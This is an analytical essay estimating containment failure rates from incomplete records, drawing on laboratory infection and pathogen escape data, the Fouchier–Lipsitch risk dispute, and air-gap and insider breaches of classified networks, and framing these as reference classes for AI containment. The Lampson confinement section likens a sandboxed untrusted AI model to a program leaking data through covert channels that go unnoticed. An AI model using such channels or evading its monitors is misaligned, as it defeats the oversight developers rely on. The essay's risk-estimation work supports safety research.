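Epidemiologists face the same problem when they count infections. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a disease in which 90 per cent of infected people have symptoms, 60 per cent of those seek care, and doctors report 55 per cent of the people who seek care. Although each step loses less than half of the cases, only about 30 per cent of infections reach the official figures, so 1,000 reported cases mean roughly 3,400 infections.

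The same arithmetic can make a safe site look dangerous. Suppose one laboratory has ten breaches a year, notices 20 per cent of them and reports half of those. Its record shows one breach a year. A second laboratory has four breaches a year, notices 90 per cent of them and reports 95 per cent of those, so its record shows 3.4. An inspector who compared the two records would send help to the wrong laboratory. If the first laboratory then halved its breaches to five, installed monitoring that caught 80 per cent of them and still reported half of those, its recorded breaches would rise from one a year to two.

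*Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) uses the term surveillance bias for differences that come from how people look for a condition rather than from its actual risk. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) found strong signs of it in the rates of blood clots after surgery that American hospitals reported, using nearly 955,000 surgical discharges from 2,786 hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned patients least recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 discharges, and the quarter that scanned most recorded 13.5.

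Doctors who see more clots may also order more scans, which would explain part of that difference even after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk. However, hospitals with the most marks of quality, such as accreditations, recorded more clots than those with the fewest (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8), even though they gave preventive treatment slightly more reliably. It seems much more likely that better hospitals find more clots than that better care causes them.

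Dividing the observed figure by the chance that a failure is both detected and reported corrects for under-reporting. If that chance is 25 per cent, four reported breaches suggest 16 real ones, and the interval of 1.1 to 10.2 becomes about 4.4 to 41. A count of zero stays at zero after the correction, but its upper bound rises. If 3,000 runs produce no reported failures, the upper bound on the rate of reported failures is 1 in 1,000. If monitoring catches one failure in ten, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 100.

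The weak point is the 25 per cent, which is often a guess. If the real figure could be anywhere between 10 and 50 per cent, four reports could mean anything from 8 to 40 breaches, before allowing for chance. The best remedy is to look for failures in a second way. Epidemiologists test a sample of the population directly and compare the result with official reports. A laboratory or an AI developer could search its old records again, or stage harmless breaches and count how many its monitors detect. Staged breaches will probably overstate the share detected, because the people staging them can include only the kinds they have thought of. Using a correction factor worked out elsewhere is riskier still. Gibbons and colleagues found that the right factor varied between diseases and countries, even for two common kinds of food poisoning.

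Counts for recent periods need a further correction for detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery by the people responsible. If breaches typically take a year to discover, this year's count will be too low however good the monitoring is, and a site may appear to have improved only because it has not yet found its latest failures.

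## Infections and escapes in high-containment laboratories

Laboratory-acquired infections provide the most usable records of containment failure in biology, because a worker who falls ill usually sees a doctor, whereas a torn glove may go unnoticed. Two of the most useful rates came from a debate over bird flu. Laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin had altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, and in 2014 the US government paused new funding for such experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and tried to quantify the risk.

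### Two American rates

One infection rate comes from reports to CDC about select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates because they could do severe harm. Workers in BSL-3 laboratories caught four infections between 2004 and 2010, over fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years. That is at least 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year, or about one infection every 500 laboratory-years. Because the count is small, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from roughly 0.05 to 0.5 per cent.

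Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote "at least" because their denominator of 2,044 laboratory-years is too large. It counts every organisation registered to hold select agents, including those that worked only at BSL-2 or BSL-4, because CDC did not publish how many worked at BSL-3. The four infections all occurred at BSL-3. The correction is probably modest. In 2024, 181 of the 230 registered organisations were approved for BSL-3 work, and if the share was the same in the earlier period, the rate would rise from about 0.20 to about 0.25 per cent.

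The other rate comes from BSL-3 laboratories that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a US government research institute, runs itself. They recorded three infections in 634,500 person-hours between 1982 and 2003. That is about one infection per 100 full-time workers per year, with an interval of about 0.2 to 2.8.

The two rates are much further apart than they look. About 10,000 people a year had permission to handle select agents between 2004 and 2010, so four infections amount to roughly 0.006 per cent a year per person with access. The NIAID rate per full-time worker is about 165 times as high. Some people with access hardly ever enter the laboratory, which explains part of the gap. But it would explain the whole gap only if the average person with access spent just 12 hours or so a year in a BSL-3 laboratory, and many surely spent more. The rest could come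 from safer practice after 2003, from pathogens that are not select agents, from chance, or from unreported infections. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much each contributes.

### Newer official counts

CDC officials reviewed the select agent reports from 2004 to 2010 and found 11 infections across all biosafety levels, including four at BSL-3. *Brucella* caused six of them, the tularaemia bacterium four, and a soil fungus one, according to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013). Nobody died or passed the infection on. The officials calculated a rate of 1.6 infections per 10,000 authorised workers a year, and compared it with about 16 to 22 cases of occupational illness per 10,000 workers in other research and development workplaces.

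The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC runs jointly with the US agriculture department, received 273 reports of releases in 2024, the most recent year with US figures. The program defines a release as anything that exposes a worker or gets past the primary barriers, so most releases are much less serious than the word suggests. Officials judged that 231 of the 2024 releases involved exposure, and none made anyone ill. In 2023 the program received 215 reports, and one worker fell ill but didn't infect anyone else.

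Only 83 of those 273 reports came from the 230 registered organisations, so dividing 273 by 230 would overstate their reporting rate. The other 190 came from unregistered organisations, such as diagnostic laboratories that discover a select agent while testing a patient's sample. A year without illness is also weak evidence that the underlying rate has fallen. By the rule of three, a year with no illnesses at 230 organisations gives an upper bound of about 1.3 per cent per organisation, several times what Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated.

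Canada collects reports from a wider range of laboratories. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, counted 71 confirmed exposure incidents affecting 132 people, with one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. The country had 1,052 active licences, so there were 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences. Risk Group 2 pathogens, a less dangerous class, accounted for 93 per cent of the licences, so this is not a rate for high containment. The confirmed infection was with *Staphylococcus aureus*, which many healthy people carry in their noses. Even so, 27 of the 75 pathogens that laboratories identified in these incidents were in the more dangerous Risk Group 3, although only 7 per cent of licences were for that group.

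### From an incident to an outbreak

Most incidents do not lead to an infection. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) state in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* that CDC's 639 release reports included 11 infections. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* reports that 781 people were exposed in Canada from 2016 to 2022.

| Record | Incidents | Infections | Infections per 100 incidents |
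|---|---|---|---|
| US select agents, 2004–2010 | 639 | 11 | 1.7 |
| US select agents, 2023 | 215 | 1 | 0.5 |
| US select agents, 2024 | 273 | 0 | 0 |
| Canada, 2016–2022 | 361 | 25 known or suspected | 6.9 |
| Canada, 2024 | 71 | 3 known or suspected | 4.2 |

The Canadian share is higher partly because Canada counts only confirmed exposures, while the American totals include releases that exposed nobody. The pathogens also differ between the two countries.

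None of the 12 American infections spread to another person. If each had the same chance of spreading, that chance could still be as high as 22 per cent. The infections from 2004 to 2010 were also with organisms that seldom pass between people, so they are weak evidence of what would happen after an infection with influenza or SARS.

For a contagious virus, spreading from an infected worker to the community is much easier. Lipsitch and Inglesby collected estimates of the chance that a laboratory infection with a transmissible influenza virus would escape control and spread widely, which ranged from about 5 to 60 per cent. In a newer study, *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated a virus like the original strain of SARS-CoV-2 in a community of 1,000 people that included 20 laboratory workers. They infected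 one worker and followed the virus for 100 days. Without routine testing of the workers, 42 per cent of the simulations reached at least 50 infections, a figure within the earlier range.

Multiplying an infection rate of 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year by a 5 to 60 per cent chance of wide spread gives a pandemic risk of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year, or one pandemic for every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. The NIAID infection rate gives a risk of 0.05 to 0.6 per cent per full-time worker-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative. They noted that most work on these viruses takes place in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories, which may be safer than the ones in the data, and that countries with looser standards might have more accidents than the United States.

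### One infection in a million years

Ron Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam experiments, thought that ordinary BSL-3 laboratories were the wrong reference class for his own. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he wrote that his staff handled the virus only inside airtight cabinets, through gloves fixed to the front. The ten people with access were experienced and vaccinated, worked in pairs when handling animals, and took antiviral drugs after any possible exposure. He estimated that the laboratory would have less than one infection every million years.

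That is about 2,000 times lower than the rate from the CDC data, although Fouchier started from the same reports. Five steps account for the whole difference.

| Step in Fouchier's estimate | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting ten people with access, when the average site had 34 | 3.4 | CDC's totals |
| Counting only viruses, which caused none of the four infections | 4 | Treating zero infections as fewer than one |
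| Better equipment, training and staff | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | 65 per cent efficacy in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | 80 per cent efficacy |

Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew how much the better equipment and training helped, but he regarded a factor of ten as conservative. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called that factor arbitrary. They also objected to the other steps in his calculation. People with access spend very different amounts of time in the laboratory, so their number is a poor measure of exposure. Observing no viral infections is compatible with an expected average of up to three, which would allow a rate for viruses of 0.15 per cent per laboratory-year, only slightly below the original 0.2. And many workers in the CDC data already had vaccines and prompt treatment,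 so subtracting the benefit of these measures again counts it twice.

Accidents outside the home laboratory are the hardest for Fouchier to answer, because they can happen however good his cabinets are. In three incidents at CDC, staff sent anthrax, Ebola virus and a flu sample contaminated with a highly pathogenic strain out of high containment, believing the material was harmless. If a mix-up of this kind caused an infection only once in 10,000 years, the laboratory's total rate would still be at least 100 times Fouchier's figure, and no improvement inside the laboratory would bring it down.

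Fouchier also argued that an infection would hardly ever spread. He divided the 5 to 60 per cent chance by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would leave an exposed worker with at most one contact, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets. He concluded that an infection would pass to someone else less than once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that dividing by 5 to 8 for reduced shedding was more realistic than dividing by 100, even if everything went well.

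Quarantine helps only if somebody notices the exposure. If one infected worker in five did not notice it and went home as usual, quarantine would reduce the average chance of spread by a factor of about 5, not 100. Those workers would miss their antiviral drugs too, so the drugs and the quarantine would fail together. This common-cause failure makes it unsafe to multiply the separate factors, even when each is accurate.

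The dispute matters more when many laboratories do the same work. *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape* (Klotz, 2015) calculates the chance that at least one infection would reach the community if 30 laboratories worked for ten years, using a formula that combines small chances over many trials.

| Chance per laboratory-year | Where it comes from | Chance over 300 laboratory-years |
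|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | CDC data | 45% |
| 2 in 10,000 | Klotz's guess for a laboratory with rigorous practices | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Fouchier's estimate | 0.03% |

Klotz considered even 0.03 per cent too high, given how many people a pandemic could kill. But his highest figure probably overstates the chance of an escape. To calculate it, he assumed that each infection would go unnoticed and be carried into the community, whereas the four infections in the CDC data were detected and spread to nobody.

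Fouchier pointed out that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. That record can't settle the argument, because even if 30 laboratories had each worked for the full ten years, the rule of three would only put an upper bound of 1 per cent a year on their infection rate, which is higher than any rate in the table. The most plausible rate for a laboratory like Fouchier's is somewhere between the two extremes, since Klotz and Fouchier both guessed a factor of ten for rigorous practices. They differ mainly over the further factor of 200, which depends on how exposure is counted and on safeguards working independently when they are needed.

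### What event trees add

Fouchier's calculation follows a single path from an accident to an outbreak, whereas an event tree follows many. The tree starts with something going wrong, such as a dropped tube, and branches at each barrier depending on whether the barrier works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that path, and adding the chances of all the paths that end in an infection gives the total chance of infection.

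Suppose workers drop ten tubes a year. One in ten lands outside a cabinet, the worker's respirator fails one time in 100, and an unprotected worker has a one in ten chance of infection. This would cause 0.001 infections a year, or one every thousand years. But a worker who drops a tube while hurrying may also have fitted the respirator badly. If respirators fail one time in ten when a tube is dropped, there would be an infection every hundred years.

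A tree can represent a laboratory that does not exist yet, or show which barrier is worth improving. Cohen and colleagues used their simulation in this way to compare schedules for testing workers. Testing once a week reduced the chance of 50 or more infections from 42 per cent to 30 per cent with a poor test and slow isolation, and to 20 per cent with a better test and faster isolation. Testing five times a week reduced it to between 12 and 19 per cent. The comparison between schedules is probably more reliable than the 42 per cent, which depends heavily on how contagious the virus is and how many people each worker meets.

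Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy, assessed the risks of this research for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the assessment put the chance of an accident in the United States causing a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent a year, a fiftyfold range. The paper doubles these figures to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies them by four to cover research worldwide, assuming that a quarter of it takes place in the United States. The resulting estimate of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year is no more reliable than those two multipliers.

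Gryphon also had to borrow error rates from transport, chemical plants and the nuclear industry, because it found no comprehensive study of how often people make mistakes in biological laboratories. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, two members of the firm, later called for basic research to fill such gaps.

### How much is human error

In *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, Klotz (2019) argued that laboratories' own incident reports already contain enough information about mistakes. He attributed to human error 594 of the 749 incidents (79 per cent) reported to the Federal Select Agent Program from 2009 to 2015, and 86 of the 128 (67 per cent) reported to NIH from 2004 to 2017. In one incident, a researcher was closing the lid of a centrifuge when it caught on a wrench that somebody had left in the way. The wrench knocked over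 a plate of samples, which spilled half its contents on the bench.

These shares depend on what counts as an error. Klotz counted broken rules, wrong judgements and failures of skill, which included needle sticks, spills and animal bites, though someone else might call a bite from a struggling animal bad luck. In Canada, Tran and colleagues found that reports cited human factors, meaning mistakes and cut corners, in 62 per cent of the incidents in 2024. But the average incident had more than two root causes, and reports also cited equipment problems in 34 per cent of incidents and problems with written procedures in 38 per cent. A worker who skips a step in an unworkable procedure has made an error, but better discipline may not be the best way to prevent similar errors.

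The causes of actual infections are much less clear. The NIH reports included 11 infections, separate from the 11 in CDC's review, and the laboratories confirmed human error in only three. In the other eight, neither the worker nor the managers knew how the infection had happened. Human error may well have caused many of them, but it is still worrying that nobody noticed an accident before most of the infections, because post-exposure drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure.

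Klotz also argues that human error depends little on the biosafety level, and that ordinary BSL-3 laboratories are therefore a fair guide to more elaborate ones. Data from the US Army's infectious disease institute provide some support. In 2010 its staff entered BSL-3 laboratories 40,631 times and had 15 potential exposures, about one in 2,700 entries. They entered BSL-4 laboratories 11,011 times and had three potential exposures, about one in 3,700. The rates are similar, but three events are too few to show that they are the same.

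A high share of accidents due to human error does not by itself show that better engineering is useless. If a laboratory eliminated every mechanical failure by replacing its equipment, it would have fewer accidents, but human error would cause 100 per cent of them. Klotz needs the rate of human error per hour or per procedure to support his argument against Fouchier, and that rate can't be calculated from a percentage of incidents alone.

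### How pathogens got out

Pathogens can also escape from a laboratory without infecting a worker. In several of the best-known escapes, people released material through an ordinary exit, such as an exhaust, a drain or a parcel, believing it was safe.

At Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union in 1979, staff at a military plant failed to replace a filter, and anthrax escaped into the city, killing more than 60 people. At Lanzhou in China in 2019, a factory making animal vaccines used out-of-date disinfectant, which left live *Brucella* in its exhaust. The local health authority had confirmed more than 3,000 infections by September 2020. Both sites handled far larger quantities of bacteria than an ordinary research laboratory would.

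In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease appeared on farms near Pirbright, in southern England, the site of a high-containment laboratory and a vaccine plant. Investigators concluded that a defective waste pipe had contaminated the soil and that construction vehicles had carried the mud to the first farm. The outbreak infected 278 animals and cost about £200 million. The builders probably did not know that the mud was dangerous, so they could have followed every rule inside the laboratory and still spread the virus.

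Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years. Its staff thought they had killed the bacteria before shipping them. Each delivery looked like a success, so nobody had a reason to look for a fault, and the live bacteria in the earliest shipments went undetected for more than a decade.

SARS, which has not re-emerged naturally since its original outbreak, escaped from laboratories in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003 and in Beijing in 2004. In Beijing, two researchers were exposed to samples that colleagues had not fully inactivated. The two researchers infected others, and one person died. Sources count these escapes differently. Cohen and colleagues describe three laboratory-associated outbreaks, one in each place, but an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts six escapes because it treats four infections at the Beijing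 laboratory separately.

These cases can't provide a failure rate, because they are famous failures and there is no matching count of sites that had none. They do show that rates of laboratory-acquired infection miss some escapes, since the pathogens at Pirbright and Dugway could leave without a worker falling ill. An overall escape rate would need to combine infections with escapes through waste and shipments, and nobody seems to have a good rate for the latter. Klotz reports that the US Government Accountability Office found 11 cases of incomplete inactivation beyond the ten that regulators had identified, but nobody routinely counts how many batches laboratories inactivate.

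These counts should exclude Covid-19, because scientists and governments still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident or an infected animal, and a failure rate should include only failures whose cause is reasonably well established. Including it would make little difference to the rate of infections per laboratory-year, since it would add one case to several, but its death toll would dominate any estimate of deaths per accident. The counts should also exclude the 1977 influenza epidemic, because some researchers suspect an accidental release but nobody has confirmed one.

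### A check against the Soviet weapons programme

Shulman (2020), in *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release of pandemic bioweapons?*, calculated how many infections the Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest ever to work with dangerous pathogens, should have had if the American rates are roughly right. The programme had about 50,000 staff over 20 years, or a million person-years. Counting only the 10,000 or so scientists gives 200,000. At the NIAID rate of about 1 per cent a year, these totals imply between 2,000 and 10,000 infections.

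No official total exists to compare with this. Shulman relied on *Biohazard*, a memoir by Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, but warned of concerns about its reliability. Alibek described 20 scientists infected with glanders (a bacterial disease), three accidents with plague, and a researcher who died after accidentally injecting his thumb with Marburg virus. He reported one or two accidents a week during one stressful period. He thought accidents had killed dozens of staff, perhaps more than 100.

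Shulman considers these accidents consistent with the NIAID rate, and the deaths allow a slightly sharper comparison. In a collection of 3,921 laboratory infections up to 1974, about 4 per cent were fatal. If a similar share of Soviet infections were fatal, 50 deaths would mean about 1,200 infections. At the select agent rate of 1.6 per 10,000 people with access, the whole programme would have had only 32 to 160 infections, which is hard to reconcile with dozens of deaths, so the memoir fits the NIAID rate better. But Soviet safety standards were probably worse than American ones, so the NIAID rate could be too high for American laboratories and match the Soviet programme only by coincidence.

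The same history shows why the absence of pandemics is poor evidence of good containment. Shulman found that the programme worked overwhelmingly on diseases that do not spread widely between people, such as anthrax and tularaemia. Smallpox was the main exception, and there was a vaccine for it. In 1971, a weapons test on the Aral Sea infected people on a passing boat. Ten people caught smallpox, three of them died, and the authorities vaccinated about 50,000 people to stop the outbreak. The programme could have had thousands of infections without starting an epidemic because of the diseases its workers handled.

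### Infections that nobody reports

The United States has no universal, mandatory system for reporting laboratory accidents, as the local news outlet 13News Now has noted. Select agent laboratories must report accidents, but the rules cover only about four dozen types of pathogen. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis is not one of them, although it was involved in four of the incidents reported to NIH. NIH requires reports only about pathogens containing recombinant DNA, which is probably why it received none from BSL-4 laboratories over 14 years. Reporting is voluntary for accidents that neither system covers.

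A legal duty to report does not guarantee a report either. CDC received 16 select agent reports in 2004 and 269 in 2010, though the rules had applied throughout, and its officials thought most of the increase probably came from better outreach and guidance. If laboratories were failing to report most releases in 2004, they may also have failed to report some infections, though an illness is harder to ignore than a spill.

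The Army institute's figures show how much a change in recording can affect an incident rate. The rate in its BSL-4 laboratories rose almost fivefold, from 0.054 per cent of entries in 2010 to 0.261 per cent in 2011, after the institute began to log small holes and tears in the outer layer of workers' gloves. Potential exposures in those laboratories fell from three to one over the same period.

*Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018) is a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). It arose from a similar concern that organisations reporting no incidents for several years might be under-reporting, and might be more dangerous than those that reported regularly.

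Nobody knows what share of BSL-3 infections is reported to the authorities. If it were one in four, the true rate would be 0.8 per cent per laboratory-year, rather than the reported 0.2 per cent. Blood tests could reveal infections that workers did not notice or mention, but Lipsitch and Inglesby found that many high-containment laboratories do not carry them out routinely.

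## Breaches of classified networks

A classified network has to keep secrets in, but military officers also need imagery, reports and software from outside. Somebody has to carry these across the air gap.

Containment can fail in several ways. An official may put a secret file on a less protected network by mistake, which is called spillage. A person with a clearance may take material on purpose. Hostile code may get onto a classified network and try to send secrets out. The public knows a good deal about a few insider leaks, something about hostile code, and very little about spillage, although spillage is probably the most common of the three.

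### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973) described the underlying difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. An accounting program, for instance, has to read a firm's books, but the firm doesn't want it to send their contents to anyone else.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. The program can leave a copy of the data in storage that its owner can read later. It can hide a message in a legitimate channel, such as the amount on a bill that the owner has to receive. Or it can use what he called a covert channel, which nobody intended to carry information. For example, a program can slow down the whole computer by working harder at some moments than at others, and another program can read a message from the pattern of slowdowns.

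The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program. Lampson thought this impractical, because even an ordinary request to the operating system can carry a message. The alternative is to list every channel and block each one. He believed the number of channels was finite but doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that operators could close the storage and legitimate channels with little penalty, but that closing the covert ones seemed to slow the system unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding option was to tolerate some leakage and limit how much information a covert channel could carry.

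A developer with an untrusted model in a sandbox is in much the same position as Lampson's customer. Lampson remarked that a customer can see when a program gives wrong answers, but will generally see no sign that it has leaked data. A count of known leaks is therefore likely to be too low even when nobody is hiding anything.

### Hostile code across the air gap

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 malware toolkits then known to cross air gaps. All were espionage tools that relied on USB drives. Some attackers infected an ordinary computer and waited for an employee to carry a drive from it to the isolated network. Others apparently had a collaborator at the isolated site.

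Researchers regularly demonstrate more exotic routes. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a new one in October, which works only on a computer that is already compromised. ESET found no publicly disclosed attack that used a covert physical channel of this kind. Such a channel would be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody uses one. But attackers had little need for one while people kept carrying drives across the gap. The drives, like the parcels that carried live anthrax out of Dugway, were part of the staff's ordinary work.

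The best-documented case is the infection of US military networks in 2008. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reports that analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) found malware that October on SIPRNet, which carries classified material, and then on JWICS, which carries top-secret material. The most likely explanation was that somebody in Afghanistan had used a thumb drive at an internet café and then plugged it into a classified computer. Investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, but never identified the first one or determined how long the malware had been on the networks.

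William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, called the incident "a significant compromise" (Daniel, 2010, *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures*). But officials found no evidence that any secret document had reached an enemy, so the infection was a breach but not a known escape. Hodgson, Shokh and Balk (2022) report in *Many Hands in the Cookie Jar*, a RAND Corporation study, that removing the malware took 14 months. Former officials they interviewed blamed American carelessness ("We did this to ourselves," one said) at least as much as the foreign intelligence service suspected of writing the code.

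The analysts noticed the malware because it was sending signals to request instructions. A program that sent fewer signals might have gone undetected for much longer. Before the discovery, senior officials had put the chance of such a breach close to zero. In remarks reproduced by CHDS, a US centre for homeland security studies, Lynn later admitted that nobody in the department had believed an intruder could get into its classified networks.

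Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, went undiscovered for years. The plant's network was probably isolated from the internet. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues traced the earliest known version to November 2007, when somebody submitted a sample to a public malware-scanning service, and found signs that work had begun two years earlier. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, notes that no antivirus company understood the sample at the time. Symantec, the security company where McDonald and colleagues worked, dates Stuxnet's public discovery to July 2010, a year after the early version was programmed to stop spreading.

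The plant's unreliability probably helped conceal the attack. Iran's centrifuges broke down so often that engineers had built a system to keep the process running around the broken ones, and a few more failures would not have looked strange. Langner points out that nobody outside knows how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems inspectors saw there in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. The public record therefore has no firm count of the machines affected, even though this is the most closely studied air-gap crossing in history.

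### Recent cases

Malware was still crossing air gaps on USB drives in the 2020s. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026) relays a Nikkei report that infected drives had spread malware inside a closed Japanese army network for nearly a year. The army began using the drives in March 2024, during relief work after an earthquake. In February 2025 a soldier complained that a computer was running slowly, and a scan found the malware. Six of eight drives carried it. More than 50 computers had been connected to the infected drives, and nearly half of those handled classified data, such as unit movements.

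The Japanese army required staff to scan drives on receipt and during use. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site, reports the army's own findings, published in September 2026. A member of the force had brought in the infected drive outside the normal purchasing process, nobody had scanned it before use, and the army could not trace where it came from. An inspector who read only the rules would have judged the scanning requirement sound.

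TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports ESET's finding that the GoldenJackal group stole data from air-gapped government systems at least three times. These count as escapes, since the data reached the attackers. The security firm Sygnia investigated what may be the longest intrusion on record. Antipov (2026), in *Китайские хакеры 10 лет шпионили внутри изолированной сети*, reported in June that Chinese hackers had spied inside an isolated network for ten years before anyone noticed. Companies isolate networks too, so this case should count as a classified breach only if there is evidence that the network held state secrets.

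An air gap can lengthen the time it takes to detect a breach. Security companies find most new malware through reports that their products send back from customers' computers. As ESET points out, a computer on an isolated network sends no such reports. The operator has to monitor the network alone, with whatever tools and staff are inside.

### Insiders

Insiders' jobs give them access to air-gapped networks, so they do not have to get past the air gap. Four Americans with clearances were responsible for the best-known leaks since 2010. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents in 2010. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's files in 2013. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, passed the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks, which began publishing details of them in 2017. Jack Teixeira,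 who maintained computer systems for the Air National Guard, shared classified material with an online chat group until the leak became public in 2023.

All four had passed the vetting. A background investigation screens people mostly before they get access, so the remaining barriers have to stop someone the organisation already trusts. In Teixeira's case, colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need and supervisors had told him to stop, but nobody acted firmly enough to end his access.

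Manning's case also illustrates Lampson's point that it is hard to list every channel. In November 2008 the Pentagon banned thumb drives because of malware on its networks. The ban was unpopular with officers who used the drives to move combat imagery, and the Pentagon later lifted part of it. Because the ban was meant to keep malware out, it did little to stop Manning from copying files onto discs.

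The cases so far differ widely in how long the breach lasted and in how it came to light.

| Case | Approximate time before discovery | What led to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| US military networks, 2008 | Unknown | The malware sent out signals |
| Stuxnet | At least 2 years 8 months | Security researchers outside the plant found it |
| Japanese army | 11 months | A computer ran slowly |
| Manning | A few months | Someone she had confided in reported her |
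| Snowden | Several months | Newspapers published the documents |
| Schulte | Almost a year | WikiLeaks published the material |
| Teixeira | More than a year | The documents spread online |

In three of the four insider cases, the authorities learned of the loss, or at least of its scale, because the material appeared in public. An insider who sells documents to a foreign intelligence service gives no such signal. The lags in the table come only from breaches that were eventually discovered, so the typical lag for all breaches is probably longer.

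Publication does not always reveal who was responsible either. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing NSA hacking tools. Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core* described an investigation still running 15 months later. Anyone tallying breaches would not know whether to list that loss under insiders or outside attackers.

### Missing counts and missing denominators

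There is no well-established public series of spillages comparable to the reports on select agents, and calculating a rate would require one. Spillage should be the easiest of these failures to count, because it is frequent and the person responsible often reports it. Governments do collect some figures. Executive Order 13526, which sets the American rules on classification, requires agencies to notify an oversight office when somebody knowingly or negligently discloses classified information to an unauthorised person. This requirement doesn't cover every spillage, since a secret file on the wrong network may never reach an unauthorised reader.

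Governments withhold information about breaches mainly for security reasons. If a government announced how many intrusions it had found last year, a foreign service could estimate how many of its own operations were still undiscovered. An account of the causes would point to weaknesses that might still exist. Governments that do disclose breaches tend to do so late. Lynn publicly described the 2008 infection almost two years after its discovery, and the Japanese case took 16 months to reach the newspapers.

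The denominator is also missing. Air-gap crossings could sensibly be measured against the number of times somebody carries a drive across the gap, and spillage perhaps against the number of files that staff move or send. Governments publish neither figure and may not know them. Hodgson and colleagues found that in 2008 the Pentagon had no complete count of the devices on its classified networks. Officials began to count the infected computers, but one interviewee thought this was a distraction because the number was likely to change daily.

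In 2010, Lynn gave totals of 15,000 networks and 7 million computing devices, but these cover the whole Defense Department, including its unclassified systems. Dividing the one known breach by either number would give a reassuringly low rate that is meaningless for classified networks.

ESET's list also counts toolkits, not breaches, and any one of the 17 may have worked against a single target or against fifty. The toolkits span about 15 years, but four of them came to light in the first half of 2020. Attackers may have been unusually active in those six months, but it seems at least as likely that researchers were. ESET knew of another three, almost a fifth of the list, only from the CIA documents that Schulte leaked, and that leak was itself a containment failure.

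These records can still correct a starting estimate that is too close to zero. They show that hostile code can cross air gaps maintained by governments with large budgets and strong reasons to keep it out. They also provide a lower bound, since European governments lost data from air-gapped systems at least three times. They provide no upper bound, because outsiders don't know how many networks had no breach or how many had one that went unnoticed.

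### An estimate per cleared person

Insider leaks are the only kind of failure with an official denominator, because Congress requires a regular report on how many people hold clearances. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, counted 4,243,937 people eligible for access to classified information on 1 October 2019. Of these, 2,949,756 had access.

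The numerator takes more judgement. The leaks by Manning, Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira make four in the 16 years from 2010 to 2025. The period begins roughly when the official tallies do, since the one for 2012 was only the third ever prepared, according to Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. If the number of eligible people had been 4.24 million throughout, the total exposure would be about 68 million person-years:

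4 leaks ÷ 68 million person-years = about 1 leak per 17 million person-years

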